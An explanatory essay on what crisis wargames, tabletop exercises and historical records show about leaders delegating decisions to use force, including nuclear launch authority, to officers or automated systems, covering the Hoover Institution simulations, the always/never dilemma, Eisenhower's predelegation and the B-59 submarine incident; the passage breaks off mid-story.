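# What crisis simulations reveal about when humans delegate decisions to machines

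## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine, and how do simulations study it?

Delegation means giving another agent, human or machine, the authority to decide and act without further approval. Armed forces could not work without it, since no president or general can approve every shot. Researchers now also ask whether leaders would give that authority to a machine that can pick a target and fire on it. They have seen few leaders make this choice in a real crisis, so they simulate crises and study the people who play the leaders.

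In one such staged crisis, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are sailing near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats crowd the ships, and their crews have shot at a US helicopter with light weapons. The American crews are overworked, and their defences cannot keep up with the threats. The commander of the strike group asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships, tells friend from foe and ranks the targets. It has passed its tests, but no one has used it in a crisis. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each use of force. According to the players' briefing, firing by itself makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because it engages targets faster. Only the president can authorise the system's use, and the players, as deputy cabinet officials,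 must recommend an answer.

Suppose the president agrees to allow automatic fire. This delegates authority twice. The president lets the commander decide when to switch the system on, and the commander, by switching it on, lets the system decide when to shoot. Switching it on is also automation, which means letting a machine carry out a decision, including one to use force, once somebody has turned it on. Delegation and automation can also occur separately. A president who tells a captain to fire at will delegates without automating anything. A gun that aims itself but waits for the gunner to pull the trigger automates the aiming and leaves the decision to fire with the gunner.

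Predelegation is an older practice, in which a leader authorises human subordinates in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from the most famous example, an authorisation President Eisenhower gave in May 1957. It let American commanders use nuclear weapons if there was plainly no time for the president, or a lawful stand-in, to decide. The commanders themselves had to judge whether there was time. For centuries, naval captains sailed under looser orders of the same kind because nobody could reach them far out at sea.

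### The human and the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe people's role by their place in a "loop", the repeating cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can only veto its actions. A human out of the loop has no part once the system is running. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses the terms in much this way, and Human Rights Watch built its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* on the same division.

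The strike group's options run along this scale. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) lists the players' options: the AI could pick the target and fire, the AI could pick the target while a human decided whether to fire, or humans could do both. A human who decides whether to fire is in the loop. Automatic fire could put people on the loop or out of it, depending on whether an officer is watching and has time to intervene, which the options don't specify. This omission matters because having a supervisor doesn't always keep a human on the loop. Human Rights Watch treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop.

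The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), draws the lines differently. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may find, track and rank the candidates and choose when to fire. The setting in which the AI picks and the human fires is therefore hard to classify, because the semi-autonomous label fits well only if the officer really chooses the target instead of just letting the machine's choice go through.

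American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, though officials often say it does, as Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment. Boats with people aboard would not clearly qualify as targets under that exemption. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

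A weapon's owners don't always let it do everything it can. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operators still make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the head of Anduril, which makes the drone. Engineering alone can't explain this arrangement, because someone chose it. The simulations try to explain such choices.

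### Authority, conditions and advice

"Giving AI control" can mean several arrangements that researchers need to distinguish. When an official authorises a machine to act, the authority takes effect at once. For example, once the strike group's system is set to automatic fire, it can shoot without anyone's consent.

An official can also set up a machine to act only if some condition holds, for instance that a nuclear attack has hit the country. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes it as an automated system for launching a retaliatory strike. Leaders keep all their powers until the condition is met, but the decision to delegate was made earlier, perhaps by years, when someone chose the condition, chose how sensors would detect it and armed the device. Predelegation works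 similarly, except that an officer with advance orders can judge that the president never meant them for the situation at hand, while a machine applies the test its designers gave it.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides, so no formal authority passes to the machine. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, stresses that such tools shape how people frame a problem and which options they notice. In practice, the person may approve whatever appears on the screen. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, warn that a person in the loop may not be enough to keep an AI from "effectively running the show". Evidence about delegation does not carry over to decision support, or vice versa, because a leader could refuse to let a machine fire and still accept every target it proposes.

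### Nuclear weapons and the always/never dilemma

Much of the argument about delegation concerns nuclear weapons, where a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors and links that a state uses to learn of an attack and give orders to its nuclear forces. It includes the radar that detects a missile, the officers who assess the report, the president who decides and the radio link that carries the order to a submarine.

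Whoever designs such a system must ensure that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or without authorization. Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* Specialists call the measures that serve "always" positive control and those that serve "never" negative control. Feaver and Geers add that elected civilians must also control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others.

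The path of a launch order shows why the demands conflict. For a country to retaliate, sensors must give warning, the president must be alive and reachable, the order must get through, and a crew must carry it out. An enemy who breaks one of these links may prevent retaliation. Winnefeld (2019) explains that this is why the United States developed the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. A machine that launches when it detects an attack needs no living president, radio link to the capital or obedient crew, so an enemy has fewer links to break and retaliation becomes more certain. That protects a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

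A person at any of those links could also stop a mistake. An officer can doubt a radar reading, a president can wait for a second report, and a crew can question an order that makes no sense. If a machine replaces all of these people, a false alarm can cause a launch without anyone checking it.

Feaver and Geers find the same trade-off in predelegation. An officer who must act after communications fail needs everything required for a valid launch order, so a coded lock that only the capital can open would defeat the purpose. But that officer could also give an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone further down the chain. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger strategic stability if, early in a crisis, they authorise lower-level commanders to use nuclear weapons. Replacing the officer with a machine removes the risk of a reckless officer but adds the risks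 of faulty code and of sensors that an enemy can deceive.

Automation can fail the first demand too. Johnson notes that a cyberattack could stop an automated system from firing when it should, and false data could make it fire when it should not. Some devices, such as coded locks, meet the "never" demand very well, but the conflict arises when a machine takes over the decision to fire.

The strike group faces a smaller version of the dilemma. Its system has to stop a real attack without sinking a boat whose crew intended none. Feaver and Geers think the case for advance authority is much stronger for defensive weapons, because these are useful only for a very short time and their unauthorised use may do less harm. They had in mind air-defence missiles that would explode mostly over North America. A carrier firing on Chinese boats during a standoff between two nuclear powers would also be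 acting defensively, but the consequences would be much harder to contain.

### How researchers study the choice

History offers few cases to study, and governments have kept most of them secret. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior American commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Details have come out piecemeal, many in documents declassified since 1998, and the public does not know whether any such authority exists today. The documents record what presidents permitted, which may differ from what the commanders would have done.

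Newer cases are no clearer. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, but the drone's maker disputes that it acted autonomously. Rautenbach cites testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers that Israeli personnel spent as little as 20 seconds checking targets that an AI system, Lavender, had generated in Gaza. That testimony remains largely unverified. Even with complete records, nobody could tell which factor influenced a leader's decision, because the state of communications, the time available and the enemy's conduct tend to change together in a real crisis.

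In a simulation, researchers can change one feature, called the treatment, and keep the rest the same. In the carrier scenario, for instance, some teams learned that the AI system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others that it did so 95 to 99 percent of the time. Researchers use four main kinds of study, which measure different things.

A wargame is a simulation in which people make decisions in a scripted or contested conflict and face the consequences within the game. It shows what a group decides and, if the discussion is recorded, how the group reached its decision. Military games have often been single events. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and, by Rautenbach's account, helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Experimental wargames have simpler rules, so dozens or even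 hundreds of groups can play the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without. But they are still slow to run, and each team's discussion produces only one set of decisions. *AI Gone Awry Game, 2023-2024*, an archive entry by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, lists dates from August 2023 to November 2024 for their Taiwan game.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants talk through their response to a scenario, usually with looser rules than a wargame. Chivvis and Kavanagh held one about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered their experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military moves and explain the likely results. Such an exercise shows what considerations experienced people raise and what information they would want. With only one group and no comparison, it cannot show that a particular feature of the scenario caused a particular choice.

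Survey experiments are much better at isolating causes. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a scenario, so a large enough difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording. In an experiment that Chivvis and Kavanagh cite, Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg asked how willing people were to retaliate after an adversary's weapon accidentally killed Americans. They compared responses to an AI-enabled weapon with responses to one that only a human operator controlled. Survey experiments usually measure what individuals say they would do when deciding alone, without an opponent who reacts.

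Laboratory tasks have little story. Volunteers repeat a simple job, such as sorting pictures into friend and foe, with advice from a machine whose accuracy the researchers have set. Because the researchers know the right answer each time, they can count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Automation bias is following a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice even though it is reliable enough to follow. In a wargame, researchers can rarely tell either from sound judgement because the players' problem has no agreed solution, as the Hoover Institution tells its players before they start. In all four kinds of study, a wrong choice has little or no consequence for the participant outside the room.

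Four pressures might push leaders to delegate a decision to a machine. They may fear losing contact with their forces and being unable to send an order when it matters. They may not trust subordinates to carry out an order, or to hold back without one. They may have too little time to decide. Or an opponent may make an automatic response seem necessary, for example by automating its own forces. The carrier scenario combines several of these pressures, with overworked crews, defences that react too slowly and militia boats that keep coming closer. A team's vote for automatic fire would therefore not be enough by itself to show which pressure led to it.

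## Do players automate when they fear losing contact with their forces?

A president who has lost contact with the country's submarines cannot order them to fire, and an enemy who expects this may be more willing to strike first. The president cannot delegate the decision at that point either, because the authorization would have to travel over the link that has failed. Leaders who fear losing contact therefore have to decide beforehand whether to delegate, and give officers or machines their instructions while communications still work.

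The fear of losing contact has a basis in how states build NC3. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, explains that a government that wants only legitimate orders to get through keeps few command posts, connects them with few links and lets orders travel in only one direction. Unlike the internet, which still works after losing a great many connections, a nuclear network could fail if it lost one command post. Schneider thinks these posts would be very hard to hack. A successful hack, though, would tempt the hackers' side to launch a deliberate nuclear attack more than a hack of any other part would.

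Scholars disagree about what leaders would do if they thought their command system was about to fail. Ashton Carter, later the US secretary of defense, warned in 1987 that the superpowers might become frightened enough to consider striking first. Leaders might instead hedge by putting nuclear forces on alert, predelegating or automating. Hedging reduces the pressure to strike first, because retaliation no longer depends on the endangered command system, but it gives a war more ways to start by accident. Or leaders might hold back, unsure whether their weapons would work.

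### Inside the International Crisis Wargame

The best evidence on this comes from the International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Between May 2018 and May 2020 they ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at the US Naval War College, at several universities, at the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and finally online. About 71 percent of the players were American, more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and about 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts.

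Each team of four to six people plays the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power. Its rival and equal, "Other State", stirs up a revolt in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. Other State then declares that it rules the region and will protect it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State has invaded Our State, has mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first.

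Playing both scenarios takes about three hours. Nobody plays the opponent, and no umpire rules on what happens next. The second scenario starts from the same point whatever a team did in the first, so the researchers can compare all the teams directly.

The researchers varied only whether a team had an "exploit", a way to hack into Other State's NC3, and whether the team's own NC3 had a vulnerability that Other State could use in the same way. They randomly assigned teams to the four possible combinations. Every team received a handout on each point, even if it only ruled out an exploit or vulnerability.

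Teams with the vulnerability read that Other State had a way into their NC3 and that it "assesses the NC3 cyber attack would have a high probability of success". The attack "cuts off Our State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" and would be "effective for an undetermined amount of time". It would be fairly covert, although Our State might eventually be able to trace it. It was "unclear how to mitigate the NC3 vulnerability". The handout for teams with an exploit described Other State's system in almost the same words, so any difference in how players treated the two situations came from the players rather than the wording.

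Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a hack this powerful is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised system with very few backups. They chose a worst case because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave, and if even this threat had no effect, a milder one would hardly matter. A real government with several independent ways to reach its forces would probably feel less pressure than these players did.

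After discussing each scenario, each team wrote a plan and ticked its chosen actions on a list of sixteen options. Each player then filled in a survey about the reasons for the team's choices.

### Fear made most teams hold back

In the first scenario, teams relied mostly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. According to the study's supplement, *Appendix A*, 38 of the 115 teams (33 percent) put their nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. Three early sessions ended after that scenario. In the second scenario, 79 of 97 teams (81 percent) put their nuclear forces on alert and nine (9 percent) used nuclear weapons.

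The differences between the four groups were not what the fear of a first strike would predict.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit, own NC3 secure | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit, own NC3 vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No exploit, own NC3 vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No exploit, own NC3 secure | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that had a vulnerability and no exploit fired their nuclear weapons, though they should have been the quickest to fire if leaders strike first because they fear losing control of their weapons. Nine cases of nuclear use are too few to support fine distinctions, but the figures for alerts, which come from many more teams, show a similar pattern. In the first scenario, teams with only a vulnerability went on alert exactly as often as teams with neither. In the second, they went on alert least often, while almost 90 percent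 of the teams with an exploit did so.

The researchers worried most about confident teams. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned to do it at least partly by hacking its NC3. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

Players' own explanations fit these results. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. No team cited fear about the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Only one vulnerable team had a majority of players who said the vulnerability had pushed them towards nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit. Schneider had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war. In Texas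 National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 podcast interview, she says uncertainty instead left people in her games confused and anxious, and slowed them down.

However, "restraint" covers different attitudes. One team wanted to avoid nuclear war because Other State could get into its command system, but it couldn't get into Other State's. A player on another team wrote that "we didn't think we'd be able to" use the weapons. That player had lost confidence in the deterrent, which is a poor basis for lasting restraint because a leader who believes the weapons won't fire on command has a strong reason to look for a way to make them fire automatically.

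### Plans to launch without the leadership

Some teams wrote predelegation or automation into their plans unprompted. The response form, which *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reproduces, had boxes for a nuclear alert and a nuclear attack but none for predelegation or automation. Schneider and colleagues quote four of the plans, all from teams with a vulnerability.

The clearest example came from a team at the Naval War College in November 2018, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability in the milder first scenario. The team wanted to "separate part of our nuclear deterrence from our NC3 system" by giving lower-level commanders the authority to retaliate. The commanders were to launch after a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3", and the team would tell Other State about the arrangement.

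This is predelegation to people, under two conditions. The traditional one is a nuclear attack, and the other is a cyberattack that cuts the commanders off. Other State could meet the second condition by hacking alone, and Our State's retaliation would then be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war. The commanders would have to tell a successful cyberattack from an ordinary breakdown. The team's handout described the attack as fairly covert and perhaps traceable only in the long run, so the commanders might have to launch before anyone knew who was responsible.

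The behaviour of other teams shows how dangerous this condition could be. In the first scenario, 45 percent of teams with an exploit and a secure NC3 used the exploit. In the second, 82 percent of them did, as did 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Many players chose it because they thought it less escalatory than other attacks. If Other State's leaders had reasoned the same way, they could have hacked Our State's NC3 to prevent a nuclear war and triggered the launch instead. The warning might have deterred them, but nobody played Other State, so the game could not test this.

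Another team, in the second scenario, had a vulnerability and no exploit. It planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and to make clear to Other State that a first strike would get its own people killed too. The plan does not specify what would trigger the launch, or who or what would confirm that an attack had happened. If the players had something like the Soviet Dead Hand in mind, losing contact with the leadership would be part of the trigger.

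A third vulnerable team without an exploit would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level". The players may have meant to disconnect the system so that hackers could not reach it, and to let the nuclear forces run by themselves. They did not say what would trigger this, or whether "autonomous" meant machines acting without people or crews acting without orders from the capital.

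The fourth plan, also from the second scenario, had the widest trigger. The team would cut off Other State's NC3, although its handout said it had no means of doing so. It would then announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, had authority to "launch a retaliation strike" if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. No sensor can detect that a war is lost, because that is a political judgement. A submarine crew with no contact would have to decide whether silence meant defeat, and a wrong decision could start a nuclear war after the fighting had stopped. The team put "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff.

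In the plans that Schneider and colleagues quote, all four teams gave up some central control or threatened to. The plans support that claim better than the paper's stronger conclusion that players were willing to take the human out of the loop. The Naval War College team gave the decision to officers, and none of the other three clearly described a machine that would decide to launch. The team with the "dead hand" came closest, but a dead hand can also consist of standing orders to a human crew. A player from a different vulnerable team wrote in the survey that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command", which could mean giving control to people or to machines.

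Vulnerable teams also responded to this fear in other ways. That player thought the vulnerability was a reason to return to analogue equipment, which hackers would find harder to reach. Many teams planned to patch the vulnerability or demonstrate that their NC3 was resilient, even though they had read that nobody knew how to fix it. One team with an exploit assumed that Other State had already compromised its NC3 and decided to hack Other State's to buy time.

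### How common were these plans?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation or automation, but they give no number. *Appendix A* breaks down alerts, nuclear use and hacking by place and by the players' gender, age and expertise, but has no column for predelegation or automation. The four quoted plans came from four different teams, and 59 teams had a vulnerability. So at least about one vulnerable team in fifteen wrote such a plan, and the real share may be much higher.

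The missing count matters mainly because the researchers argue that vulnerability encourages teams to predelegate and automate. Judging that claim requires knowing how often teams with a secure NC3 did the same. Those teams faced the same invasion and the same mobilised nuclear forces, and some may have predelegated just because they thought a first strike could kill the cabinet. Before the games, the researchers expected vulnerable teams to predelegate and automate more often than others, but the group comparisons they published cover only alerts, nuclear use and hacking.

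The evidence linking vulnerability to delegation therefore comes from what the teams wrote. The link is explicit in the Naval War College plan, since the team wanted to separate its weapons from the NC3 that Other State could attack. It is much weaker in the plan to launch after a lost war, because a country can lose a war while all its communications still work.

The open form makes the plans that mention delegation more convincing, because nobody had suggested it to the players. But it also makes plans that don't mention delegation harder to interpret, since those teams may have rejected it, never thought of it, or assumed that their commanders already had such orders.

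Players also faced only half of the always/never dilemma. Their handout warned that their weapons might not fire when they should, but the game never confronted them with weapons that fired when they should not. A team could order a dead hand in the last ten minutes of a session and never experience a false alarm with the system switched on. Giving some teams a history of false alarms would show how many still wanted a dead hand.

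Nuclear expertise did not make teams noticeably more cautious. About half of the teams included someone with a nuclear background. In the second scenario, 81 percent of these teams went on alert, the same share as among all teams, and they accounted for six of the nine cases of nuclear use. The published tables do not show whether experts were more careful about delegation.

### A feared loss and a real one

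The players feared losing contact with their forces but never lost it. This is realistic for a cabinet deciding whether to predelegate, because it has to choose before any contact is lost. But real communications seldom fail all at once. A president might reach the bombers but get no answer from the submarines, or receive an acknowledgement that looks wrong. That president would know more than the players did and might be far more frightened.

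The game also had no one playing the officers who would receive the cabinet's orders. Predelegation depends on how an officer interprets silence from the cabinet, and on whether that interpretation matches what the cabinet meant. Only a game with players in both roles, and a communication link between them that fails, could test this.

A later series from the same group comes a little closer to this question. Schneider's archive entry, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, describes two sets of treatments, one on how a state's early-warning network is built and the other on cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms such as submarines and bombers. In the briefing slides, Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game* (2023), two states dispute an island. On the sixth day of the crisis, amid skirmishes and suspected sabotage, communications with the island become "increasingly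 difficult". The disruption affects only the island, though, and the players can still give orders to their nuclear forces.

This series could supply the missing numbers. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Plan* (2023), a response form, does not name its game but matches the maritime one, in which players also choose "nuclear orders". It has one box for putting forces on alert and predelegating launch authority to commanders, and another for doing so "if there are concerns about ability to command/control nuclear weapons". There is also a box for automating the weapons to launch on warning of an enemy launch.

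Players who fear losing control of their weapons can tick a box on the form to give authority to officers, but they have no such option for a machine. The automation box applies only to warning of an attack. Printing an option also prompts people to consider it, and the slides include a sample plan in which a team has predelegated launch authority to the commanders of individual platforms. If many teams ticked the box for officers, some would only be following that example.

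I found no published results from the maritime series, and no game or exercise in which the organisers cut leaders off from their nuclear forces. Someone could run such a game fairly cheaply. The Hoover Institution has stopped collecting data from the International Crisis Wargame but still publishes the script, briefings, handouts and surveys for others to use. The organisers of a new version could leave some orders unanswered halfway through and see whether players change their plans.

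### Do secure states have less reason to automate?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes that whether a real government would respond to this fear by automating depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability. AI offers a nuclear force some advantages, such as speed and endurance, but also brings new ways to fail. A state that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains too little from the advantages to justify the risk, while a state that doubts it could retaliate has more to gain and may accept the risk. Other things being equal, then, the more a state trusts its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

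This would explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2022 the Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects states that see themselves as highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate. He also mentions Russia, where officials have talked about a nuclear-armed underwater drone and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed bombers. But he attributes Russia's interest to its perceived weakness in conventional forces, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Russia therefore fits his rule imperfectly, because a state could feel that weakness and still have complete faith in its ability to retaliate.

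Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence and calls the matter an empirical question that should become clearer in the coming years. He also sees reasons for even insecure states not to automate. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want weapons that work and stay under their control. A military that fears losing its leadership in a first strike might in theory fully automate its early warning, but he thinks this is less likely in practice because militaries increasingly understand how algorithms fail.

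The International Crisis Wargame comes close to testing the rule, although its players had no AI system to adopt. The vulnerability handout told teams that Other State could probably stop them from launching, which directly undermined confidence in a second strike. All four quoted teams that loosened central control had received this handout, as the rule predicts. Without rates for the other groups, this is only mild support, especially as the researchers chose the quotations to show the effect of vulnerability.

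Other results count against the broader claim that insecurity makes states reckless. Teams that doubted their ability to retaliate did not put their forces on alert more often. Nuclear use was most common among teams that had a secure NC3 and an exploit, and these teams had good reason to trust their second strike. They took risks because they thought they could disarm the enemy. These results don't contradict Horowitz's rule, which is about the use of AI, but a government with a secure arsenal can still be dangerous in a crisis.

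Schneider later argued that states without a secure second strike may have to rely more on alerts and on predelegation to the crews of deployed weapons, which raises the risk of accidental use. Her wargame results give some support to her point about predelegation but none to the one about alerts. The comparison is loose because she was writing about hackers who blind a state's intelligence centres, while the players feared an attack that would stop their launch orders.

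Confidence in a second strike also depends on enough weapons surviving an attack and on the order to use them arriving. The players had reason to doubt only that the order would arrive. Delegation helps with that problem, but it does nothing for missiles that the enemy has destroyed. (Uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for months might keep more weapons hidden, as Horowitz notes, but that is a different use of automation.) Cold War presidents predelegated the authority to launch even though the United States had one of the two largest arsenals in the world. American leaders could expect many weapons to survive and still worry that no president would be left to order their use.

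The rule and the game also cover different timescales. Horowitz writes about what states build, test and deploy over many years, while the players had part of an afternoon. In a crisis, a cabinet can authorise its officers to act the same day, but it cannot design and install an automatic launch system it has reason to trust that quickly. A government that wants a machine to take over when contact fails has to build it in peacetime, when the fear is weaker and there is more time for objections.

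Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces have a reason to hand over authority in advance, but they can give it to either a person or a machine. A trusted submarine captain with sealed orders solves the problem as well as a machine does, and can still use judgement. A leader needs another reason to prefer the machine, such as doubt that the captain would obey.

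## Do leaders turn to machines because they distrust their subordinates?

Leaders may worry that an officer will refuse a valid order to fire, out of conscience, fear or disbelief. They may also worry that an officer will fire without an order, after misreading the situation or losing patience with the leader's caution. These risks correspond to the "always" and "never" halves of the always/never dilemma, respectively.

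A machine seems to solve both problems, because it has neither a conscience nor a temper. Johnson explains that it appeals to a leader who fears refusal because retaliating after a nuclear attack can no longer prevent the catastrophe. A human might well decide against it, while an automatic system doesn't depend on anyone's resolve. But machines can fail in both ways too, so a leader who distrusts an officer still has to ask whether a machine would do better.

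### An officer or a machine?

Suppose a leader expects to lose contact with the nuclear forces in a war and must choose in advance between a commander with standing orders and an automatic launch system. The comparison depends on eight quantities. The values in this table are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Imaginary value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of a nuclear attack during the crisis | 0.02 |
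| c | Chance that central control fails if the attack comes | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the commander then fails to retaliate | 0.3 |
| m | Chance that the machine then fails to retaliate | 0.05 |
| u | Chance that the commander launches wrongly | open |
| f | Chance that the machine launches wrongly | open |
| F | Loss from a failed retaliation | 100 |
| W | Loss from a wrongful launch | 1,000 |

W is ten times F because a wrongful launch starts a nuclear war, whereas a failure to retaliate comes after one has started.

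The commander's failure to retaliate matters only if an attack comes, central control fails and the commander then does not fire. The expected loss from this is a·c·r·F. Adding the expected loss from a wrongful launch gives a total of a·c·r·F + u·W for the commander and, by the same reasoning, a·c·m·F + f·W for the machine. The machine's total is smaller when

a·c·(r − m)·F > (f − u)·W

The left side is what the leader gains from the machine's greater dependability, and the right side is the harm from its extra wrongful launches. With the values in the table, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 100, or 0.25. Dividing by W gives 0.00025. So the leader should choose the machine only if its chance of a wrongful launch exceeds the commander's by less than 1 in 4,000.

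That limit is strict, considering how little this leader trusts the commander. Even if the commander were certain to refuse and the machine certain to work, the limit would rise only to 1 in 1,000. Showing that a machine meets the original limit would also be hard. If the commander would never launch wrongly, a government would have to run the machine through about 12,000 realistic crises without one false launch to be 95 percent confident that it met the limit.

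The result depends heavily on the leader's values. A leader who thinks failing to retaliate is as bad as starting a war by mistake would also set F at 1,000, and could then accept an extra risk of up to 1 in 400.

A leader can also authorise nobody and accept that there will be no retaliation if central control fails. In the example, the expected loss from this choice is a·c·F, which is 1. Standing orders for the commander give a smaller expected loss only if u, the commander's chance of launching wrongly, is below 7 in 10,000. This is why fear of a rash commander has a different effect from fear of a disobedient one. If u is 1 in 1,000, a machine whose chance of launching wrongly is just under 1 in 800 would be better than the commander, but authorising neither would be better than both.

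The model treats obedience and restraint as separate qualities, although in people they are probably linked. An officer trained never to hesitate will seldom refuse a valid order, but may also be quicker to act on a false one. The model also keeps the chance of attack the same regardless of what the enemy knows about the arrangement.

### Eisenhower's few trusted commanders

Eisenhower gave human commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that put the president's 1957 authorisation into practice. The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major assaults on large American forces abroad, and they lapsed once a commander could again reach the president or a lawful stand-in. For forces abroad, they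 mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones, so if Soviet-led armies had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower was reluctant to trust officers far down the chain of command. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He was also concerned that these commanders might pass the authority on, according to another document, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, got declassified. He did not want the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, for instance, to have it without specific presidential approval. Burr describes Eisenhower's worry that officers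 might use the weapons because of an accident, misinformation or loose wording, but does not mention officers who might refuse to use them.

Burr concludes that Eisenhower had great confidence in his top commanders, but at least one of them gave grounds for doubt. Feaver and Geers report that General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. That would have been a first strike launched on his own judgement. Feaver and Geers consider the risks of predelegation tolerable only if commanders keep to its terms with complete integrity.

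Later presidents kept similar limits. In a 1964 memorandum, McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson, whom he advised, that senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers. In other cases, they had to make every effort to reach the president short of endangering their command's survival. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, the commanders could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

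Officers can also be as rigid as machines if their orders leave them no choice. Feaver and Geers describe a plan called Furtherance. If the president was dead or missing, it provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them. An officer who followed the older orders might have attacked a country that had not attacked the United States.

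All this evidence comes from documents written at the time, but it has gaps. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which contains instructions for the bomber force, describes an emergency in which procedures approved by the president have confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and nobody can communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed the description of what happens next.

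### Isolated officers on the B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 is the usual example of what a cut-off subordinate might do. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers trapped it and dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its officers were exhausted, had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether a war had begun. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, became furious and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm Savitsky down.

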